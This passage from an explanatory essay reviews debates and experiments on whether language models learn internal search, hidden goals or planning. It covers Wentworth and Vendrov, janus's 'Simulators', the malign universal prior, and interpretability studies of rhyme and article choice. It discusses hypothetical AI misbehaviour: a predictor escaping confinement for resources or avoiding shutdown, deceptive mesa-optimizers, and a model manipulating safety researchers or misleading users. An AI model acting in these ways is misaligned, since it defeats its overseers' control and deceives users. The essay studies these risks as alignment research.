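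Wentworth gave two reasons why unfamiliar problems don't always need new heuristics. First, there are general methods for producing heuristics. The best understood is to ignore some of the constraints and solve the easier problem that remains. Without its walls, a maze's shortest path is a straight line to the exit, so a solver can use straight-line distance to decide which parts of the real maze to explore first. Second, heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Someone with little free time should look for an open slot first, whether they are planning a meeting, a workout or a holiday.

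Search can also call itself to solve smaller problems of the same kind. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route-finder can look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento and from Sacramento to Seattle. One procedure that accepts any start and destination takes less space to store than a separate procedure for each trip. Wentworth argued that varied training makes a network need generality, and that the preference for compactness leads it to build that generality from a few reusable parts. Thane Ruthenis added that the world also exerts a direct pressure towards such general methods, since agents constantly meet situations for which they can't have memorised a response. A similar pressure exists in machine learning when training doesn't repeat its examples. Wentworth called this a "very good and important point" that he had missed.

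A program can find the same best route through the eight towns without trying every order. For each group of towns and each possible last town in it, the program works out the shortest route once, then reuses the result in longer routes. This takes about 1,350 readings instead of 35,280, and for 12 towns about 56,000 instead of 439 million. So the computation needed to try every order is a poor guide to how much search needs in general. Still, 1,350 is well above the limit of 100, and the nearest-town rule needs only 28.

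This partly changed Vendrov's mind. In a comment on Wentworth's post, he wrote that general methods for producing heuristics were a strong reason to expect something like A*, a route-finding algorithm that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which partial route to extend next. He now thought such algorithms were substantially more likely to emerge in networks despite the computation they require, and he added Wentworth's arguments to his list of caveats. But he thought the argument from recursion applied only to recurrent networks, not to the transformers then in use, and he still thought the compression argument was wrong for the machine learning of the time.

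### What the two of them meant by search

Some of the disagreement was about what "search" meant. Vendrov used the word for a process that evaluates multiple candidates and returns the best one, and he considered a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. A* and gradient descent may evaluate millions. He guessed that a person working on a hard problem evaluates a few dozen and relies on abstraction and analogy for the rest, which he called "not very search-like". He put Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves systems of linear equations directly, at the least search-like end. Wentworth's definition seemed to him to include it, along with every other kind of optimization.

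Another commenter complained that the definition seemed to include even lookup tables. Wentworth answered that it excludes methods that work on only a small number of problems. Oliver Sourbut suggested requiring that the process weigh its proposals in some way. An expert who considers a single proposal, judges that it will work and stops there would still count, because the expert would have tried something else if the proposal had looked bad.

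The 2019 definition mentions a search space and high-scoring elements, so its wording is closer to Vendrov's sense. Wentworth's sense better fits the reason people were worried, because a system that can take almost any goal and return a workable plan is dangerous with the wrong goal, even if it considers very few candidates.

A network could also combine search with heuristics. A commenter called tailcalled expected networks to learn many heuristics and use them to make a search much more efficient. Vendrov agreed that this was possible and might already be happening. He wouldn't call the result very search-like if the search took only a few steps from a good starting point, because whatever chose the starting point would have done most of the optimizing. In the town problem, such a network would build a route with the nearest-town rule, then try swapping neighbouring towns on it.

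Even if compactness favours search, it may not favour a fixed objective. One participant in the original discussion pointed out that a network could compress its objectives as well as its plans. It would store a general rule for producing a suitable objective from the current situation, then search for a way to achieve it. Wentworth's version of search can accept many goals, so something else has to determine which goal it receives.

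### Whether human ability depends on search

A commenter on Vendrov's post challenged him to describe an algorithm that is as capable as a human but doesn't use search, since people are the main example of general problem solvers. Vendrov admitted that he had only vaguely suggested hierarchical control, in which higher-level controllers set targets for lower-level ones. He doubted that search explains why humans are so much more successful than other species. He found it more plausible that the explanation is language and imitation, which let people accumulate knowledge and coordinate on a huge scale.

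The commenter replied that search can be important even if culture matters too. People built steam engines without first evolving over generations to be better at building them. The commenter thought a bundle of heuristics could have built them only after long evolutionary trial and error.

The reply is persuasive against the idea that humans only follow inherited rules, but Vendrov's claim wasn't quite that. An engineer learns much from earlier engineers and may need to compare only a few designs. This is general-purpose search in Wentworth's sense but only weakly search in Vendrov's. The engineer also works over months, with drawings and failed prototypes, so we can infer little from this example about what a network can do in 96 layers.

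Vendrov cited AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, as a very capable system that probably doesn't evaluate many possibilities before it acts. AlphaZero with its tree search, by contrast, considers tens of thousands of positions before a move. He was less sure about AlphaZero's network on its own, which learns to imitate the results of that search, but expected that it doesn't search either. The commenter thought the network was probably the clearest case of search in any existing system. Both soon suspected that they were using different definitions. Later experiments examined what game-playing networks compute internally.

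The commenter also said that if Vendrov meant only that networks won't literally go through solutions one by one, the claim didn't matter much for alignment. Vendrov answered that he meant more broadly that networks won't behave as if they were going through solutions, especially in situations unlike their training. His main argument doesn't establish this, because it concerns how much a network can compute, and a well-chosen set of heuristics might behave very much like a search while using a fraction of the computation.

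### Parameter volume and function norm

Wentworth thought that training favours compact programs because more settings of a network's weights produce them. If a policy needs few of the network's parameters, the others are free to vary, so training is more likely to land on a setting that produces that policy.

In a hypothetical network with 20 binary parameters, a policy that needs particular values for 5 of them leaves 15 free, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings produce it. A policy that needs particular values for 12 leaves 8 free, so only 2⁸ = 256 settings produce it. Drawing settings at random would therefore produce the first, more compact policy 128 times as often.

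Vladimir Nesov defended a version of this argument in the comments on Vendrov's post. He wrote that gradient descent has no access to descriptions, but it starts from a random point and selects models roughly by how they behave. If behaviours with short descriptions fill larger regions of the space of models, training will tend to end in those regions. Vendrov asked what the short description of GPT-3 was, given its 175 billion parameters. Nesov replied that he meant short relative to the alternatives, so a short description could still be 500 gigabytes.

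Nesov also doubted that a short program would search in an orderly way. He argued that most short programs that behave in a given way are not coherent optimizers, and that a mesa-optimizer might become one only much later, if it worked out a better design for itself. Vendrov agreed that the phrase "explicit search" was misleading and dropped the word "explicit" when writing about learned programs.

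Vendrov explained differently why large networks generalise. Many developers train with weight decay, which repeatedly pulls every weight slightly towards zero. He believed this leads to functions with a low L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and that a low norm isn't the same as a short description. A single weight of 100 is easy to describe but adds 10,000 to the sum of squares, while a thousand unrelated weights of about 0.1 take far longer to describe but add only about 10. A large bundle of weak heuristics could more closely resemble the thousand small weights.

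Vendrov's example for weight decay, an experiment by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, gives his argument less support. In that experiment, weight decay gradually moved a network from memorised answers to an algorithm that generalised. A low norm therefore favoured the general method, as the compression argument would also predict.

Vendrov challenged the volume argument itself with a model that multiplies its input by a single matrix, a square table of numbers. Some matrices behave more simply than others because they discard information. A 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) discards information only if ad = bc exactly, and four numbers drawn at random almost never satisfy that equation. Each simpler behaviour may take up more volume than any single more complex one, but there are so many more complex behaviours that a random draw almost always gives one of them.

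He also asked in 2022 why nobody could shrink GPT-3 by a factor of 10 or 100 if most parameters were free. He wrote that, in practice, researchers managed a factor of about two before performance fell dramatically. Lucius Bushnaq replied in the comments on Wentworth's post that having half of the directions free would already be a lot. The free directions also might not line up with individual parameters. For example, if a network's output depends only on the product of two weights, doubling one and halving the other changes nothing, but deleting either would ruin the result.

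Bushnaq had some mathematics suggesting that description length and the size of the low-loss region might be closely related. Near a good solution, the region's size depends on how many independent features the network uses and how large they are. Penalising large weights should reduce the number of features, which would shorten the description and enlarge the region. He wasn't sure that this feature-based measure was the same as description length. Vendrov said it would be a crux for him if description length and region size exerted roughly the same pressure.

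Research has continued without settling the volume argument. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* summarises a series of papers which found that simple mappings fill most of a network's parameter space and that the usual training methods are more likely to select mappings with large volumes. These findings support Nesov's premise. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) describe a stricter version, in which a network would generalise as well as one trained by gradient descent if researchers drew its weights at random until some setting fitted the data. They call it an open question whether this holds for wide and deep networks. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, June 2026) still presents volume as an alternative to the more common explanation, a bias in gradient descent itself.

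Confirming the volume hypothesis would show only that training favours mappings that are simple for a network of that design. It would not settle whether training favours search, because a search that is short in a programming language may be long and awkward in a network that can't loop. Before changing his mind, Vendrov said he knew of no explicit evidence that a search with a simple objective is the less complex option for a network. Another participant thought the broad regions where training ends up correspond to diverse bundles of heuristics that all reach about the same loss.

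### The malign universal prior

The Solomonoff prior, or universal prior, is an idealised way to weigh hypotheses by description length alone. It considers every possible program and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so a program that is 10 bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) develops Paul Christiano's argument that a predictor using this prior would give weight to hypotheses containing strategic agents. A short program can simulate a universe, and intelligent beings might evolve there. They could look for places where someone uses the prior to make important decisions, then arrange for their universe's output to predict well until a false prediction would serve their aims. In a 2020 forum thread, *Is the work on AI alignment relevant to GPT*, a commenter took this to show that "in the limit GPT-N would likely be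 catastrophic". The thread also contains a more guarded version, that GPT-N's implicit prior probably isn't the universal prior but might raise the same worries.

There were good reasons to doubt that the malign prior argument has much bearing on gradient descent. No computer can calculate the universal prior, and nostalgebraist asked in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* how beings inside the programs could reason about the prior's users when they couldn't calculate it either. Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) describes how a sceptic came to take the argument somewhat more seriously, but a comment on the post points out that any real machine would have to use an approximation, to which the argument might not apply. Christiano himself wrote in *Better priors as a safety problem* that fitting a neural network implicitly uses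 a "wrong" prior, which makes the network need more data. Running time also matters, because the universal prior doesn't penalise programs for the computation it takes to simulate a universe, while GPT-3 has 96 layers in which to predict the next token.

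## Whether the goals would belong to the model or to its characters

People feared that if a text predictor learned to search, the search would serve a lasting goal of the network's own. In July 2020 Matthew Barnett asked what such a goal might be. He imagined giving GPT-N the opening of an Alignment Forum series on auditing the cognition of machine-learning models. If GPT-N could write the post as well as a team of experts, it would automate part of alignment research. Barnett asked whether people had a specific reason to expect the post to manipulate its readers in some direction, or only a general fear of the unknown.

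### What GPT-N might want

The simplest candidate for a goal of the model's own is the training objective. A commenter suggested that GPT-N could be dangerous even if its only goal were to predict the next token, because more resources would help it predict better and it might try to escape its confinement to get them. The commenter noted that all this would have to happen within a single inference step, and didn't know whether gradient descent could produce such a system. The goal would also have to include later predictions, because computing power gained after a forward pass can't improve the prediction GPT-N has just made.

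Another candidate goal is a proxy for prediction. In the evolution analogy, people want food and company. A text predictor might similarly come to want something that went along with success in training, such as text that follows familiar patterns, and pursue it even when doing so makes its predictions worse. The analogy doesn't show which proxy it would be.

A participant called Ofer imagined a GPT-N that had learned the distribution of human writing, except that when a prompt looked like an attempt to automate AI safety research, some of the model's continuations would manipulate the researchers into starting an AI with "goal system X". This scenario is close to the malign-prior argument and has the same weaknesses.

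Krueger's argument from difficulty leads to an agent whose aims nobody can specify. Barnett had hoped for an objective that was plausible given the training incentives, and he complained that this was a general risk unrelated to GPT-N's particular training. The complaint seems fair, because whether an optimizer seeks power depends on its aim. For example, an optimizer that cared only about the current token would gain nothing from taking over a server tomorrow.

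John Maxwell's answer described a different case, in which GPT-N starts writing a post about mesa-optimizers and begins simulating one midway through. The goal would then belong to something in the text and might disappear when the text changed subject.

### Laws of physics for text

Two years later, *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous researcher janus, built a general account of language models on this distinction. It calls a trained GPT a simulator, and the characters and processes that GPT produces in text simulacra. It compares the simulator to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who fails an exam and one who passes it, so the student's failure is not a failure of physics. Similarly, the same weights can continue a grandmaster's game or a beginner's.

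Scott Alexander's summary, *Janus Simulators*, retells a story about a user who asked GPT a question and got a dumb answer. The user then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it, and got a smart answer. The model's weights were the same both times, but the second prompt called for a different character.

Janus grants that optimization occurs, since GPT's characters can plan, test hypotheses and persuade people. Janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis" holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, at whatever level of competence the text requires, up to the limit of the model's own ability. But janus argues that these goals don't belong to the model, because GPT would just as readily write a character who wants the opposite, or an accident that ruins the character's plan.

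The training data also contains no single goal for the network to absorb. The people who wrote it had incompatible aims and often pursued them badly. Many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, aren't steps towards anyone's goal.

Gwern Branwen remarked that long-time users of GPT come to see it as an agent whose only interest is playing roles. Janus compared this to thinking of physics as an agent that only cares about obeying physical law. An agent that valued accurate prediction would try to improve itself, avoid shutdown and make text easier to predict, as in the first answer to Barnett. Janus saw no reason to expect this of GPT, because training never samples the model's output and so never rewards the model for the consequences of that output.

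Janus contrasted GPT's pretraining with that of a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. One such system, which drew anime characters, always posed them with their hands hidden, because hands are hard to draw convincingly. The first network can avoid hard cases because it controls what it draws, whereas GPT in pretraining has to predict whatever comes next in the document.

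Once people act on a model's predictions, some of those predictions may come true because the model made them. The forum post *Predictors as Agents* argued that training would then favour outcomes that are easier to predict, but its author later withdrew the argument. Suppose a model gives 70% to outcome A and 30% to outcome B, and whichever outcome it predicts then happens. Events will split 70 to 30, and a model that learns to match them will stay near that split, even if B is much easier to predict in detail. Training improves the model's description of each outcome but does not push it to produce B more often.

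### What "Simulators" assumes

Janus's summary calls GPT a simulator "insofar as it is inner-aligned", and the prediction orthogonality thesis has the same condition. The argument therefore depends on the network having no rival objective, and can't be evidence that it has none. Janus acknowledged this, and the post's list of questions for later includes whether predictive models might care about some other mesa-objective, and "Why mechanistically should mesaoptimizers form in predictive learning" as opposed to reinforcement learning.

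In the comments, janus added that training incentives don't strictly limit what a model computes, so nobody could guarantee that GPT didn't care about the effects of its output. There might be arguments for expecting it to develop that kind of objective rather than another, but janus was "not aware of any convincing ones". In a footnote, janus allowed that a network might internally pursue the current prediction as a goal, even though training scores only the prediction itself. Another footnote adds janus's point that if GPT came to care about consequences, it might well care about something other than predicting text.

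Hubinger and others were fairly optimistic on this point in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They argued that predictive models present the easiest inner alignment problem they knew of, because prediction is a simple objective. This only compares them with models trained in other ways, and it depends on prediction being simple in whatever sense gradient descent favours. Hubinger and others worried more about what the model might predict. A model that expects the next passage to come from a malign AI will write what such an AI would write, perhaps without its users realising.

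### Objections to the distinction

The physics analogy is weakest in explaining where planning happens. A human chess player's knowledge is in her brain, which is part of the world that physics governs. For a simulated player, the text contains a list of moves but no brain, so any search for the next move has to run in the network's weights. Janus acknowledged that the analogy breaks down here and warned against concluding that a simulacrum's knowledge belongs only to the simulacrum.

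So the network itself is optimizing during such a search, even if we attribute the move to a character. Janus's distinction still helps describe how long the objective lasts. If the next prompt is a recipe, the network stops optimizing for a win at chess, whereas a mesa-optimizer of the kind people feared would keep the same objective.

A simulated character can do great harm even if its goal lasts only as long as one text. Charlie Steiner, commenting on "Simulators", thought it was safe to simulate a human writing in a diary, but not safe by default to simulate a reasoner who quickly finds a cure for Alzheimer's. People don't find such cures quickly, so the simulated process would have to reason in an inhuman way and have many clever ideas that work in the real world. Janus had also noted that a character that understood its situation might have reasons to influence its own prompt, even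 though the model has none.

*Agents vs Predictors* responds to the objection that a deceptive model is equivalent to a model that predicts a deceptive model. It agrees that both are similarly dangerous if they act directly in the world, but treats them as different failures because people have different ways to detect and control them. For example, rewriting the prompt may be enough if the original prompt led the model to predict a liar, but a model that is itself deceptive may just tell a different lie in response to the new prompt.

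Another complaint is that "Simulators" doesn't explain how the model simulates. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, wrote that it doesn't reduce the problem. We can explain something GPT-4 said by saying it was simulating someone who would say it, but the mechanism remains as mysterious as before. Oliver Habryka, reviewing the post, compared the model to a human actor, who does a lot of thinking that the character doesn't. An actor may study the period, notice that a scene will be hard to perform convincingly, or solve a problem with her own knowledge and then work out how the character could have solved it.

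Rohin Shah defended the idea as a way to predict what a pretrained model will write. You work out which real process most likely produced the text so far, then ask what that process would write next. He agreed that this sometimes fails, such as when the next words are the factors of a very large number, and that it implies nothing about the mechanism inside the model. Habryka replied that it is more or less a description of the training task. That seems right, so "Simulators" can be good advice for writing prompts without settling whether the network contains an optimizer. Shah still gave some probability to disaster from a vastly larger pretrained model, for malign-prior reasons.

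### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, argued in 2023 that predicting a person is harder than being one. Suppose a web page lists the outputs of a hash function, a one-way function like the one in Kosoy's game, each followed by the text that produced it. A person can make the list on an ordinary computer by choosing the texts first and then hashing them. But a predictor is given each hash before its text, so it would have to invert the function to predict the text.

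Ordinary writing has milder versions of the same problem. The results section of a scientific paper reports an experiment's outcome, which the researchers may not have been able to predict. People also make mistakes, and a predictor has to anticipate which ones. Yudkowsky compared the predictor to an actress who knows someone so well that she can play the person's errors correctly without being as error-prone herself.

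He concluded that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking like humans, because their task is different from a human's and harder. Habryka thought this conveyed the core problem with "Simulators". If the machinery behind the characters works differently from them and is more capable, their goals and limits may reveal little about the machinery.

In the discussion that followed, a commenter agreed that GPT is best thought of as a predictor, but didn't think the difficulty of perfect prediction revealed much about real models. If you played rock paper scissors and saw an encrypted version of your opponent's move in advance, perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but you could win a third of the time by guessing at random. GPT-4 was similarly very far from the best possible loss.

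The same commenter suggested comparing two ways of using a model to forecast a news event. It can predict the outcome directly, or write out, step by step, how a person would reason about the event. If the second way works better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. A much more capable model would have little need to copy, but the commenter expected AI to transform the world well before that point. Another participant added that human brains also try to predict what they sense, a task with no upper limit on difficulty. What a brain or a network learns depends on how it uses its limited resources.

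Yudkowsky's argument is persuasive against the assumption that a predictor can be no smarter than the people it predicts, but it doesn't show that the predictor has goals. A weather model can forecast storms by methods quite unlike anything in a storm, and it has no goals. Inferring an inner agent from the difficulty of the task requires something like Krueger's argument, which is uncertain because we don't know what other solutions exist.

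### Looking for a goal that persists

A goal that belongs to the network should appear across otherwise unrelated prompts, while a character's goal should change with the character. Jacob Pfau and Ethan Perez suggested a simple test of this kind, in which a prompt is filled with examples of the model behaving badly. An agent with good aims should still behave well, whereas a predictor should infer that the text is about a badly behaved agent and continue it accordingly.

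The test can identify an agent that acts openly on its goals, but not a deceptive one. A hidden optimizer trying to look like a good predictor would also continue the bad behaviour, because that is the best prediction.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a test that included a pretrained model. The model reads a message from a user who will ask for one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. In one version, the user will ask for the probability of rolling a 7 with two dice if the coin lands heads, and for a program to help poison a city's water if it lands tails. The message stops just before the result of the flip, and the model predicts the next word.

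Marks and colleagues paired each of five tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers with each of five that it avoids, and used each pair twice, with heads and tails swapped, for a total of 50 prompts. The swap cancels out any bias the model might have towards the word "heads". If it always gave heads 60%, the preferred task would get 60% in half of the prompts and 40% in the other half, which averages to 50%.

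The pretrained model on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 is based typically gave each outcome of the coin flip a probability of about 50%, as a neutral simulator of a fair coin would. This is evidence against a persistent goal that matches the finished assistant's preferences, since the tasks were chosen for what that assistant likes and dislikes. A pretrained model with an unrelated goal, or one whose only goal was accurate prediction, could give the same result. Marks and colleagues also set aside the more extreme view that a pretrained model is already an agent that makes predictions for its own ends.

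Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had further training as an assistant, gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1% in the dice example, and it also favoured the preferred task across the other prompts. This is odd for a pure simulator, because the model was predicting the user's words. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) points out that standard assistant training computes its loss only on the assistant's words, so it gives the model no direct information about what users will say.

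Marks and colleagues suggest that the network itself may have absorbed the assistant's preferences, that it may have learned to tell stories in which things go the assistant's way, or that the assistant's traits may have carried over into everything the model writes. The first explanation fits the popular picture of a "masked shoggoth", an alien creature that plays the assistant for reasons of its own. *Are We Aligning the Model or Just Its Mask* connects that picture with deceptive alignment. The coin flips don't show which explanation is right, because each predicts a bias towards the preferred task.

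If a network kept the assistant's preferences underneath every role, traces of them should appear when it plays someone else. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a probe, a small model that reads a network's internal activations, to predict one character's preferences. They then applied it while the network played another character. Across 30 pairs of characters, none of them the assistant, the predictions leaned towards the character used to train the probe, with a correlation of 0.67 after controlling for the second character's own preferences. The researchers found no particular lean towards the assistant. This counts against one shared set of preferences, at least in a form that such a probe can detect.

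A goal might also belong to neither the model as a whole nor any one character. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system misleads its users even though Bob is being honest when he says he doesn't know. Only a simple rule for choosing which character to play serves the developers' aim.

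## Evidence on whether language models plan words ahead

To plan, a language model would have to look beyond the next word, whether the goals belonged to the network itself or to one of its characters. In 2020 people could judge whether GPT-3 looked ahead only from the text it wrote, and much of the argument was about its bad rhymes.

### Rhymes and the tokenizer

Orthonormal took GPT-3's failure to rhyme as a sign that it couldn't plan. A poet usually needs a rhyme in mind before writing the line that leads up to it. A model that chooses each word without planning ahead will often reach the end of a line where no rhyming word makes sense.

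Gwern Branwen blamed the tokenizer, the program that converts text into numbered tokens before the network receives it. The numbers carry no information about spelling or sound. If "bright" is token 4,401 and "kite" is token 21,870, say, the network can learn that they rhyme only indirectly, for instance from poems in which the two words end neighbouring lines.

Branwen cited a test in which GPT-3 had to choose rhymes from a list. This takes no foresight, so a model that knows how words sound should be able to do it even if it can't plan a line of verse. Failure therefore indicates a problem with sounds. But it doesn't show that the model can plan, because rhyming can't test the planning ability of a model that doesn't know which words rhyme.

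Later models suggest that Branwen was at least partly right. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter model from the open Qwen-3 family completed couplets with a true rhyme about 60% of the time. Including endings that matched only the vowel, such as "craze" and "page", raised the figure to about 80%. These near misses look more like mistakes about how words sound than failures to plan. The tokenizer doesn't make rhyming impossible, though. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models generally rhyme more consistently than smaller ones, and models in the same family share a tokenizer.

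### "A" or "an"

In the discussion of Maxwell's post, a commenter, apparently Byrnes, gave the choice between "a" and "an" as an example of a word that depends on a later one. Someone else based an informal GPT-3 experiment on this example, described it on Reddit, and concluded that GPT-3 probably does look ahead.

Suppose a text reads "Someone who handles financial records is", and people would continue with "an accountant" 60% of the time, "an auditor" 15% and "a bookkeeper" 25%. The right probability for "an" is then 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75. If a model's choice of article changes appropriately with the description, it must be responding to something correlated with the noun that follows.

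An experiment on GPT-3's output could not show whether the network represented "accountant" before it produced "an". The network might instead have learned that talk of financial records tends to come before "an", or it might have stored "an accountant" as a single unit, like "a time" after "once upon". Planning and both alternatives would produce the same text, so researchers had to look inside the network to tell them apart.

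### Reading later words from a hidden state

Koyena Pal and colleagues showed in *Future Lens* (2023) that a single hidden state, a vector that a network computes at one position in a text, contains information about tokens beyond the next one. Hanna and Ameisen point out that Pal and colleagues did not call this planning.

That restraint is justified because a feature can help predict later words without having been computed for that purpose. Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine, who asked in 2024 whether language models plan ahead for future tokens, distinguished such features from deliberate preparation. For example, knowing that a text is a recipe helps a network predict both the current word and the next twenty, so representing "recipe" doesn't count as preparation. The network would be preparing if it computed something that didn't help with the current word but would help with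 a later one, such as a rhyme worked out early in Maxwell's poem.

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), Zhichen Dong and colleagues trained probes to predict features of a response before the network had written it. The ten models they tested had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. The probes did better on larger models within each family, but size was a poor predictor of their performance across families.

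Hanna and Ameisen objected that a successful probe doesn't show that a model plans. A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 needs no plan, yet a probe could predict many of its later numbers. They repeated a version of the experiment in which models continued a children's story with a sentence introducing a new animal. In three of the models, a probe at the end of the prompt could predict fairly well which of four common animals would appear.

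They then replaced the network's activity at that position, in every layer, with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the position had held the model's choice, the new animal should have appeared. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and most of the time the original animal stayed. The probe may have picked up something like the setting, since a story about a pond makes a duck more likely whether or not the model has chosen one. Hanna and Ameisen allow that other features might also have carried a plan, in which case replacing activity at one position would not have been enough.

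They therefore proposed a stricter standard with two conditions. The network must represent a later word in a way that causes it to produce that word, and the same representation must shape the words in between so that they lead up to it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a network might represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas". That would meet the second condition only if the representation also helped to produce "is", which is unlikely because "is" is easy to predict without knowing the capital.

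### The carrot and the rabbit

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment that came much closer to this standard. They gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To find out how, they trained a second network to represent the model's activity as features, each tending to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular word or sound. They could then trace which features strengthened which others, and test what they found by turning features up or down.

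At the line break before the second line, features for "rabbit" were already active, with "habit" as an alternative. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model much more often ended the line on other rhymes, such as "habit" in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also injected a word that didn't rhyme. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had originally written a line ending in "night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Across 25 poems, with either "rabbit" or "green" injected, the model ended the line on the injected word 70% of the time.

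The more important result is that the rest of the line also changed, and the new lines mostly made sense with their new endings. A model that was merely pushed towards the word "green" might have written its usual line and put "green" at the end. In the original couplet, the researchers traced the word "like" back to the "rabbit" features, which strengthened features for making a comparison. When they suppressed "rabbit", the wording changed to suit "habit".

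This is strong evidence that Haiku chose earlier words to suit a later one, but it comes from one model. Maar and colleagues note that the study rests on a small number of persuasive examples, and that outsiders can't reproduce it because the model is closed. Haiku also had training beyond next-token prediction. Such training may reward a model for a whole response it has written, so an early word that leads to a bad ending can lower the reward. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can prepare for a rhyme several words away, but it doesn't show that a transformer can learn to do this from text prediction alone.

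### The article test from the inside

Hanna and Ameisen traced features in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They again studied the choice between "a" and "an", using 458 descriptions of professions and objects. The two smallest models always chose "a". Performance improved with size, and the largest model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time.

In the largest model, the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" activated features for "accountant", which activated other features that promoted "an". Switching off the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", making the features for the coming noun five times as strong greatly improved its answers, while strengthening random features did not.

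When the researchers strengthened the "accountant" features again while holding all the others fixed, the effect on "an" mostly disappeared. The effect must therefore have depended on intermediate steps, rather than on the features pushing directly towards "an" because the two words so often occur together. To rule out that "an accountant" is stored as a unit, they used sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose between "is" and "are" before it gives the number. Models are unlikely to have memorised a whole phrase like "is 1 dog left", yet the larger ones seemed to represent the number and use it to choose the verb. Smaller models sometimes wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but didn't use the result in time to choose the right verb.

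It makes sense that training would teach this kind of lookahead early. Of the 458 descriptions, 105 call for "an". A model that knew only this proportion would have an average loss on the article of

0.229 · log₂(1/0.229) + 0.771 · log₂(1/0.771) ≈ 0.78 bits,

while a model that knew the noun would have none. Real text is less predictable than these descriptions, so the saving there is smaller, but "a" and "an" are so common that even a small saving adds up. The grandmaster's chess move offered a larger saving per token but almost never came up.

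The models that matter for the 2020 argument are those with no training after pretraining. The purely pretrained versions of Qwen-3 did slightly better than the finished assistants at choosing between "a" and "an", but worse at choosing between "is" and "are". They never learned to choose "is" reliably, although they got the number right. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to the training data, since further training includes a lot of mathematics. They compared only the outputs of the pretrained versions and did not trace their features.

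Maar and colleagues did intervene in pretrained models. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including the pretrained version of every one except the largest Qwen-3. In one experiment, the models answered questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?", to which both "an elephant" and "a whale" are reasonable answers. The researchers pushed the network's activity at the end of the question towards one of the nouns. This changed how often the noun appeared and, in all 23 models, shifted the choice between "a" and "an" before it.

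Their test with verbs is less convincing. They asked Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, how many of 7 keys are left after 4 are lost. Pushing the model towards "1" made it write "is" instead of "are" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers put "is" into the answer without the push, the model never wrote "1", so the changed verb can't explain the changed number. But this question gave an unusually good result, and across all the test questions whose answer was 3, the push changed the number only 9% of the time.

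### Rhyming with and without a plan

Rhyming turned out to need less foresight than orthonormal had supposed. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines of couplets to complete. The larger models showed little sign of a plan when they began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending became active and directed attention back to the last word of the first line. The model then copied that word's rhyme sound and produced a word that matched it. When the researchers strengthened the line-ending features earlier in the line, most of the models rhymed more than two tokens early, and sometimes kept on rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

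This is much like the free-writing ESRogs described in 2020, with a look back near the end of the line. A rhyming couplet is therefore weak evidence of planning.

To test for a plan directly, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line and strengthened those from a different couplet. The larger models then used the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, and the wording of the second line changed too. But the new wording didn't seem to make the new rhyme more likely. When the researchers removed the last word and had the model supply it again, with the features still altered, it produced the new rhyme about equally often after the old wording and the new.

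The exceptions were short phrases. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers strengthened such features in ordinary stories, the model sometimes wrote a phrase that suited the word, such as "had a recurring dream". Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs were coherent, contained the word and led up to it properly.

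Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they averaged a model's activity at the end of 85 lines with that sound. To push a model from one sound to another, they added

1.5 · (average for the new sound − average for the old sound)

to its activity at a single position. After the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Pushed towards the sound of "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In all but the weakest models, the new rhyme appeared about as often under this push as ordinary rhymes did without it.

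That result alone doesn't show planning. The method worked in every model when the researchers changed the last word of the first line, but that change would also alter the rhyme in a model that used the word only just before rhyming. Their other test is more informative. They removed the last word of a couplet's second line, hid the first line, and had the model fill the gap. If the line's earlier words were chosen to lead to a particular rhyme, the model should produce a word with that sound more often than chance, even without the first line. All 23 models produced the rhyming sound more often than chance.

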